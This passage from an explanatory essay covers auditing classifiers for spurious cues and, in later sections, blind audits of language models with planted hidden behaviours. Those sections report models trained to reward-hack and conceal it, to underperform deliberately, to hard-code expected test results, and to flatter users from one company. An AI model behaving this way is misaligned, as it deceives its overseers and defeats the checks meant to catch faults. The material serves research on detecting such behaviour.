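Real images can also reveal a cue without a synthetic picture. *SALVE*, which extracts features from a network's activations and then edits the network's weights, found a "tower" feature this way. The test images that activated it most included both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, apparently because the network relied partly on this feature to recognize older, column-shaped pumps.

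A column is part of such a pump, so this feature is less clearly spurious than a bird feeder. But suppressing the feature slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it lowered that accuracy. Detecting a tower seems to make the network less likely to predict a chain saw, an association that would be hard to notice by looking at chain saw images.

### Graffiti on freight cars

ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and classifiers trained on them learn to associate the two. Neuhaus and colleagues reported this cue among others, and later researchers have used it to demonstrate other methods.

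*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how a network builds up a prediction. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from each layer, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers then estimate how much each feature u affects the class output m through a feature d in the next layer:

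I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. They start with the most important features in the last layer and work backwards, keeping the top three in each layer.

For one photograph of a freight car with graffiti, the network's "freight car" feature drew on the graffiti, container and wheel features in the layer before it. This resembles f₃ more than f₂, because the graffiti adds to the evidence from the object's own parts. A picture optimized for the class output would therefore probably include graffiti.

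The researchers repeated this for seven classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported spurious cues. For each class, they found a feature for the cue using one image that contained it. They then switched that feature off and measured how well the class output separated images of the object from images that showed only the cue.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUROC, object against cue alone |
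|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| With the cue's feature switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| With SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Neuhaus and colleagues' SpuFix removes the positive contributions of all the components they marked as spurious in a class. Switching off a single feature, found from a single image, gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is strong evidence that the features affect predictions, but it does not test whether they can be used to discover unknown cues, because the researchers knew which classes had a cue and chose images that contained it.

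Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to flag cues automatically. They train a set of sparse features, called concepts, to imitate part of the computation in a vision transformer. They calculate from the trained weights how strongly one concept tends to influence another, and multiply this by how often the two are active together. To check these influences, they remove the ten most important concepts for each of 50 classes. This lowers the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained transformer from 0.70 to 0.44, while removing random concepts lowers it to 0.66.

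To find spurious cues, they choose the concept that most influences a class output and compare the other concepts that feed into it. They count a concept with a strong influence as spurious if it is rarely active on images of the class, and as causal if it is often active. Their two examples, graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", match Neuhaus and colleagues' findings.

Some images in the data must contain graffiti, though nobody has to point one out, and people still have to look at the most activating images to name a concept. Two correct examples are also little evidence of how often the rule raises false alarms. Some rare features are relevant. For example, an activation atlas for "artichoke" contained purple flowers, which Carter took to be the plant's blossoms. If few photographs of artichokes show blossoms, the rule could flag the blossoms as spurious.

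A cue that is common in the class is a more serious problem for the arthritis engineer. If 90% of her arthritis radiographs had the tag, the rule would probably count it as causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images from three datasets. The engineer would likewise need arthritis radiographs from hospitals that do not use the tag.

### Cues outside the object

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for spurious cues by their position in the image. They divide each image into 196 tokens, remove one token at a time, and record how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Their score is the largest fall caused by a token outside the object's bounding box, divided by the largest fall caused by one inside it. A score above 1 means the most influential token is outside the box.

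The three tested transformers have the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, learned first from unlabelled images. The table gives average scores for correctly classified images, including the three classes at the top of all three networks' rankings.

| Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
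| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

Kang and colleagues examined several hundred images to find out why scores were high. In some sports photographs, the networks relied on the people rather than the ball, which might fill only one token. In other images, they relied on a watermark. But some high scores had more to do with the annotations. An image labelled "space bar" usually shows the rest of the keyboard too, and some bounding boxes miss part of the object.

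The method can find new cues because it does not start from a list of known ones, though Kang and colleagues note that others have reported similar problems in ImageNet. It needs an image that contains the cue and a box around the object. In a case study of breast X-rays, it showed that networks sometimes relied on tissue outside the breast. A score above 1 on a tagged radiograph would be a useful warning for the arthritis engineer, who would not have to think of the tag beforehand.

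The method misses graffiti as a spurious cue because it is painted on the freight car, inside the bounding box, and so counts as part of the object. The method can also miss a cue that the object makes redundant. Suppose the network's confidence is f₂ = max(s, 0.9c), and a radiograph has both a damaged joint and a tag, each filling one token. Removing the tag leaves the confidence at 1, while removing the joint lowers it to 0.9. The score is 0/0.1 = 0, which suggests that the network ignores the tag, although the tag alone would produce a confidence of 0.9.

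A network may also use different regions in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for recurring patterns in these regions. They compare the audited network's attribution maps with those of two other networks. One learned the same task from data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, was balanced across the labels, and the other learned to predict the attribute itself. If the audited network and the attribute network emphasize the same regions, beyond what the balanced network would explain, the method treats those regions as evidence of a shortcut. It then sorts images with similar maps into groups, usually eight.

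They tested this on five datasets after strengthening a known correlation in the training data. In the chest radiographs, 90% of the images with fluid around the lungs came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. The accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 0.41 for a ResNet-50 trained on these images and 0.12 for one trained on balanced data. The maps linked the shortcut to the shadow of the breast and other areas below or outside the lungs.

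Grouping the images helped find errors. In one group of face photographs, the network misjudged hair colour in nine of the ten most typical images. Most of these showed blond men, who were rare among the blond people in the training data. But when Achara and colleagues masked the regions they had linked to the shortcut, the gap between subgroups shrank for some networks and grew for others, so the maps do not reliably identify what causes the gap.

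This method locates a known cue. It needs enough images labelled for the suspected attribute to train a balanced network, so an engineer would have to think of the tag before she could label her radiographs as tagged or untagged.

### Traces of the camera

Some cues would be hard to recognize in any picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. Photographs of different subjects tend to have different traces. For example, photographs of football are often taken with a longer focal length than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. A network can use the traces to help identify the subject, although people cannot normally see them.

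Stojnić and colleagues looked for spurious cues without asking anyone to interpret a picture. They first trained a simple classifier to predict details such as the camera model or the amount of JPEG compression from a network's activations. The classifier did substantially better than chance, so the activations contained this information.

Then they tested whether the information interferes with recognition. They classified each test image by finding the labelled images that the network represented most similarly. In one condition, only images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, only images of the wrong classes did. If a network ignored compression, its accuracy would be the same in both conditions. Compression affected the networks they tested, and it had a stronger effect on those trained on a larger version of ImageNet, where compression is more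 closely related to the label.

These networks also differed slightly in how they were trained, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and applied it to a varying share of the class's images. The trained networks became more sensitive to compression as this share increased. They also became better at predicting the camera's manufacturer, which suggests they had learned to detect fine traces in general.

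The effect was mild with ordinary ImageNet data, but reducing it may still help on unfamiliar images. When Stojnić and colleagues varied the colours of the training images, blurred them and converted some to greyscale, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of this gain could have come from the model relying less on colour, since sketches have little of it.

An auditor who used the methods of Neuhaus and colleagues would probably miss such a cue. The five training images that activate a component most might all come from the same camera, but she would see only five unrelated scenes. In an optimized image, the camera's trace would look like a faint, fine pattern, similar to the noise that regularizers and random transformations are meant to remove. Stojnić and colleagues found the cue because they suspected it and had records of how the images were made. Radiographs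 usually come with similar records, so an engineer could check whether her network's activations reveal which scanner produced an image, even if she sees no difference between the images.

### Cues that nobody has found

Researchers tend to publish the cues they find, such as the arm that appears in a picture of a dumbbell. A picture that looks normal attracts no attention, even if the network relies on something the picture omits. The published cases therefore show that visualization can expose an unknown cue, but unlike experiments with planted cues, they can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

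Even a search of all 1,000 ImageNet classes does not solve this problem. Neuhaus and colleagues marked 322 of about 10,000 components and found no harmful cue in 767 classes. Those classes might still have cues among the components the researcher never saw, cues that appeared alongside the object in the synthetic picture, or cues the researcher did not recognize. A picture of a damaged knee with a small hospital tag would fail the first of the three conditions because it mainly shows the knee.

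Such searches can miss cues. In the supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues describe three classes, "koala", "indigo bunting" and "mountain bike", for which they found spurious features and Singla and Feizi had found none.

Comparing two searches of the same classes could also give a rough estimate of how many cues both missed. Suppose one search finds 100 cues, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second search found 40% of the cues on the first list. If it also found 40% of all cues, there are 80/0.4 = 200 in total. The two lists together contain 140, so both searches missed 60.

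This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, and these two are not. Both examined the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and both relied on people to recognize what they saw, so camera traces would probably be on neither list. A cue that was easy to find in one search was probably easy to find in the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

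The later work on graffiti and bird feeders has the same limitation. Recovering these two cues shows only that a new method can find what an earlier search already found, and they may be among the easiest cues to find in ImageNet.

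## What an auditor may conclude from a visualization

Suppose the arthritis engineer visualizes her network and sees nothing unusual. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely the network was to rely on a spurious cue in the first place, how often visualization detects such networks, and how often it flags normal ones.

### What a clean result is worth

Let π be the probability of a spurious cue before the audit, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cue after a clean result is

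P(cue | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

Suppose π is 10%. For d, the engineer can use 25%, the share of spurious-cue networks that caricatures flagged in Denain and Steinhardt's test. The engineer can estimate a from their detection rule, which flags a network if its average anomaly score is higher than those of all 12 reference models. If a new normal network is exchangeable with those 12, each of the 13 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the rule flags the new network with probability 1/13, or about 7.7%.

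With these rates, 1,000 audits would give the following results on average.

| Network | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a spurious cue | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Normal | 69 | 831 | 900 |

Of the 906 networks with a clean result, 75 rely on a cue, so a clean result lowers the engineer's probability that a network relies on one from 10% to only 8.3%. Of the 94 flagged networks, 25 rely on a cue, so a flag raises that probability to about 27%. A flag is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result, but a flagged network is still probably normal.

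If the detection rate is zero, as it was for caricatures on networks with missing classes, a clean result does not lower the probability that a network is faulty. All 100 faulty networks are among the 931 with clean results, which is 10.7%. The probability rises slightly because every network the method flags is normal, which leaves fewer normal networks in the clean group.

With the same false-alarm rate, the method would have to detect about 56% of spurious-cue networks for a clean result to halve the engineer's probability to 5%. Lowering the probability to 1% would require detecting about 92%.

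### How little data the rates rest on

The 25% detection rate is based on caricatures flagging one network out of four, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 81%. Over this range, the probability of a cue ranges from 2% to 11% after a clean result and from 1% to 54% after a flag. The engineer therefore cannot be sure that a flag is evidence of a cue.

The four networks were also not a random sample, since each was trained with a different share of images that had an overlaid number. The network trained with numbers on every image lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images, so an auditor could have noticed a problem without any visualization. If this was the one network that caricatures flagged, they missed all three less obvious cases.

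Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with two other networks for measuring visual distance, and caricatures again flagged one in four spurious-cue networks. This suggests that the result does not depend much on how they measured distance, but they tested the same spurious-cue networks each time. With caricatures of a single layer, the number flagged varied from none to two.

The false-alarm rate is even less certain because it comes from an assumption. If the researchers compared each reference model with itself, as their formula implies, the reference scores are too low, and a new normal network could exceed all 12 much more often than one time in 13. If the rate were 25%, the same as the detection rate, the engineer's probability would stay at 10% whether or not the network was flagged. If the rate were 50%, a flag would lower it to about 5%.

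Harmless differences in design or training schedule could raise the false-alarm rate further, because the reference models differed only in their random starting points.

Researchers would have to test 36 spurious-cue networks without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 92% of such networks. They would also have to test normal networks outside the reference set. Even then, the result would apply only to similar cues and networks.

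The calculation also assumes that a program compares the pictures. No comparable rates exist for a person who looks at an optimized image without knowing what to expect. The trigger benchmark cannot provide them because its participants saw no pictures from normal networks.

### From a suspicious picture to a finding

Suppose the engineer's optimized image shows something like lettering. To test whether lettering affects the network's output, she can alter radiographs and measure how the output changes.

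The auditor should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "adding this hospital tag to an untagged radiograph of a healthy joint raises the arthritis output by at least 0.2". "The network seems to notice text" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. She should also decide in advance which radiographs to use and how many.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used such thresholds to check whether 13 language models from AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours, really had those behaviours. Under requirements registered beforehand, a model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven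 of the 13 models met both requirements, so even a planted behaviour needs checking.

The engineer then inserts the tag into untagged radiographs, keeping everything else the same. If she has tagged radiographs, she also removes the tag from them and fills the gap with the surrounding background. In the earlier example, where s is the joint damage and c is the strength of the tag, these edits distinguish f₁ = s from f₂ = max(s, 0.9c), even though both can have the same optimized image.

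| Edit | Change in f₁ | Change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the tag to a healthy joint | 0 | +0.9 |
| Add the tag to a moderately damaged joint (s = 0.5) | 0 | +0.4 |
| Remove the tag from a healthy joint | 0 | −0.9 |
| Remove the tag from a badly damaged joint (s = 1) | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who removed tags only from radiographs of badly damaged joints would wrongly conclude that the tag does not affect the network's output. She should therefore include healthy joints, where nothing else raises the output. Similarly, if the tag raises the output only on images from a portable scanner, adding it to other images has no effect. A negative result applies only to the kinds of image she tested.

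The edit itself could also change the output, because a pasted rectangle has sharp edges and covers part of the image. To rule this out, the auditor makes control edits, such as pasting a blank rectangle of the same size in the same place, or a tag with scrambled lettering. When she tests the effect of removing a tag, she can fill in an equally large area that never had one as a control. The COVID-19 study similarly compared swapped side markers with random patches.

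The effect of the tag is the difference between the two kinds of edit:

effect = average of [f(x with tag) − f(x with control)]

In an invented example with 200 radiographs, the tag raises the output by 0.30 on average and the blank rectangle raises it by 0.05, so the effect is 0.25. If the difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of 0.4 across radiographs, the standard error is 0.4/√200, or about 0.028, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.19 to 0.31. The tag clearly has some effect, since the interval excludes zero, but the claim that the effect is at least 0.2 is plausible but not certain, since the interval extends slightly below 0.2.

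As a further check, an auditor can test both inserting the tag and removing it. These edits should move the output in opposite directions if the network responds to the tag, but would tend to move it in the same direction if the network merely responded to signs of editing.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses a version of this test for language models that classify documents. An auditor asks the model for a label and two exact quotes that support it. The model then classifies the quotes alone and, separately, the document with the quotes removed. If the label stays the same without the quotes, something else in the document may be responsible. The model's quotes determine which passages are removed, so the auditor does not need to have a trigger in mind, but the model might not quote the trigger.

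An experiment of this kind can establish a trigger because it measures what happens when a tag appears on an otherwise normal radiograph. The two versions of each radiograph differ only in the edit, and the control shows what editing alone does. A visualization does not provide this measurement, so it cannot establish a trigger by itself, even if the lettering came from the network and not from the regularizer or the image generator.

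### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation. They also advise combining it with other methods, including dataset images, but warn that even this combination may be unreliable.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, similarly argue that a method can be useful without testing a hypothesis. It can give researchers an intuition that leads to a hypothesis, which they then test by other means. They also warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand something even if the picture is misleading. A picture of lettering might therefore make the engineer too confident that she has found the problem.

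The standard of evidence can be lower for exploration because mistakes do less harm. If nine out of ten suspicious pictures turn out not to indicate a problem, the engineer loses only the time spent on nine unnecessary experiments. But if she rejects or approves the network because of how a picture looks, a mistake could affect patients.

The more cues an auditor tests after exploring many visualizations, the more likely she is to get a false positive. If she tests 20 cues that have no effect, each at the 5% significance level, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. She should therefore retest any positive result on radiographs that she did not use in the first test.

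The builder of a model can change its visualizations without changing its behaviour on natural images, so a regulator or other third party that did not train the model cannot rely on the visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues draw the same conclusion about third-party audits. An insertion-and-removal test is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures the model's outputs on the inputs that matter, but a regulator still needs to know which cue to insert.

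### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can correctly describe a model's fault without being told what it is. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a language model and another group tries to find it.

Sheshadri and colleagues summarize an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of four blinded human teams detected the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely or to compare tools, and the same teams could not repeat the audit once they knew the answer.

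Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately performed below their ability. This suggests that auditors sometimes need more than a model's answers, but it does not show that examining internal features would have worked.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so researchers can repeat an audit many times. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), excluding tool output. A second language model then grades its guesses. Tools that query the audited model with many varied prompts helped the agent most, while sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

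To use the sparse autoencoders, the researchers ran every model on the same 50 generic prompts, whatever its planted behaviour, and gave the agent descriptions of the most active features. One prompt, for example, asked what the model is not allowed to say. The agent was therefore in a similar position to an engineer who makes caricatures of untagged radiographs, because it could see a feature related to the planted behaviour only if that feature was active on these ordinary prompts.

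Internal features sometimes provided a lead that querying the model then confirmed. In one case, the researchers had trained the model on documents to make it sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and had used the milder training against confession. The agent found this behaviour in only one of 16 runs using conversation alone, but in eight with sparse autoencoders. After seeing features related to regulation and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias.

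Other tools did even better on the same model. Activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words, led to 14 successes in 16 runs. Two tools that only query the model led to 15 successes each.

In other cases, the features were relevant to the behaviour but the agent did not find it. One set of models hard-coded the expected test results when they could not solve a programming problem. The features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of looking for hard-coded results.

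Internal tools did worst on models with the stricter training against confession, where they lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.5 percentage points when the behaviour came from documents and by 3.8 points when it came from example conversations. An unhelpful tool can lower the success rate by making the agent waste its limited time on false leads.

### Whether the auditors found the trigger

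It matters to the engineer whether these auditors identified the inputs that trigger a behaviour or only the behaviour itself. The human teams in the game by Marks and colleagues looked for an objective, which is a general tendency, so their success does not show that auditors can find a specific trigger.

Some models in AuditBench flatter the user all the time, so they have no trigger to find. Others give researchers at the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback but behave normally with everyone else. The agent's instructions require it to name the behaviour and its trigger, or to report that the behaviour is always present. For each suspected trigger, the agent should compare the model's answers with its answers to a similar prompt, an unrelated prompt and a neutral one. This is much like the engineer's control edits.

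The success rates do not distinguish between identifying a trigger and identifying only a behavioural tendency. The grading model checks whether any guess captures the core of the planted behaviour, and a guess could do this while describing the trigger imprecisely.

The behaviour towards Anthropic researchers is the clearest case of a discovered trigger. The agent rarely found this behaviour through conversation, and none of the tools that inspect or alter the model's internals helped. A tool that makes the model write the user's messages instead of its own let the agent succeed in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. The model had in effect generated an example of its own trigger, as activation maximization is supposed to do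 for an image classifier. However, this worked because the model had learned from conversations or documents that mention such users.

These audits also cannot provide a false-alarm rate. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this and could make ten guesses without penalty. An engineer who does not know whether her network has a fault would have to test up to ten guesses, all of which might be wrong.

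*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design that includes models without planted flaws, so researchers can count how often an auditor reports a flaw that they did not plant. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can send any inputs to a clinical prediction model and receives its predictions as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. The researchers add the flaw inside the tool that returns the predictions. They checked for all 32 models that a flawed model's replies have the same form as those of its clean counterpart, so the auditor cannot tell the two apart by format.

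A model can behave unexpectedly even without a planted flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models and found that 20.3% contained a message that the model had invented and attributed to the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stricter training against confession. An error in the training data caused the problem, and they retrained the models after correcting it. An auditor who compared the original models with normal ones would have been right to call them anomalous, but the invented messages would not have helped her find the planted behaviour.

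### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations can help evaluate a model only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call an interpretation predictive if it specifies in advance what the model should do under given conditions, so that an experiment can test it.

They illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to give the word "doctor" a grammatical gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and both interpretations fit the training data. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two interpretations, because it should activate the neuron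 only if the neuron responds to doctors.

The engineer has the same problem if every tagged radiograph shows arthritis. She would need a tagged radiograph of a healthy joint to learn whether a unit responds to the tag or to the arthritis, so an interpretation is most useful to her if it holds for inputs unlike those in the training data.

Lee and colleagues question whether sparse autoencoders meet this standard. They cite earlier research in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also cite findings that an autoencoder's features depend on its training data, and that autoencoders used to detect spurious correlations often fail on data from outside the training distribution. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, and as only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They base their argument on other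 researchers' experiments and do not measure how often such failures occur.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for images. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which does not guarantee that a feature will detect its concept on new kinds of data. A feature that correctly stays inactive on unfamiliar images may also be unreliable on familiar ones.

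The study also compared features with the original activations on Imagenette, a small image dataset. It used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A linear classifier on the original activations scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, which had more help from labels, but it suggests that an engineer might find no feature for the tag even when the network's activations clearly encode it.

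Some evidence also favours sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, learned only from text, also responded to images of the same concepts. One feature responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. The images are a demanding test because they are very different from the text used to train the autoencoder, but the researchers call these observations very preliminary. Features can therefore carry over to new kinds of input, but an auditor cannot assume that a particular feature will.

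*Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates an interpretability tool by how much better an agent predicts a language model's behaviour with the tool than without it. The paper cautions that it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

Researchers could test feature visualization for auditing in the same way. They could show one group of engineers a network's optimized images, then ask both that group and a second group that hadn't seen them to predict the network's output on pairs of radiographs, with and without a tag. If the first group predicted the tag's effect no better than the second, the images would not have helped, however clear or realistic they looked.
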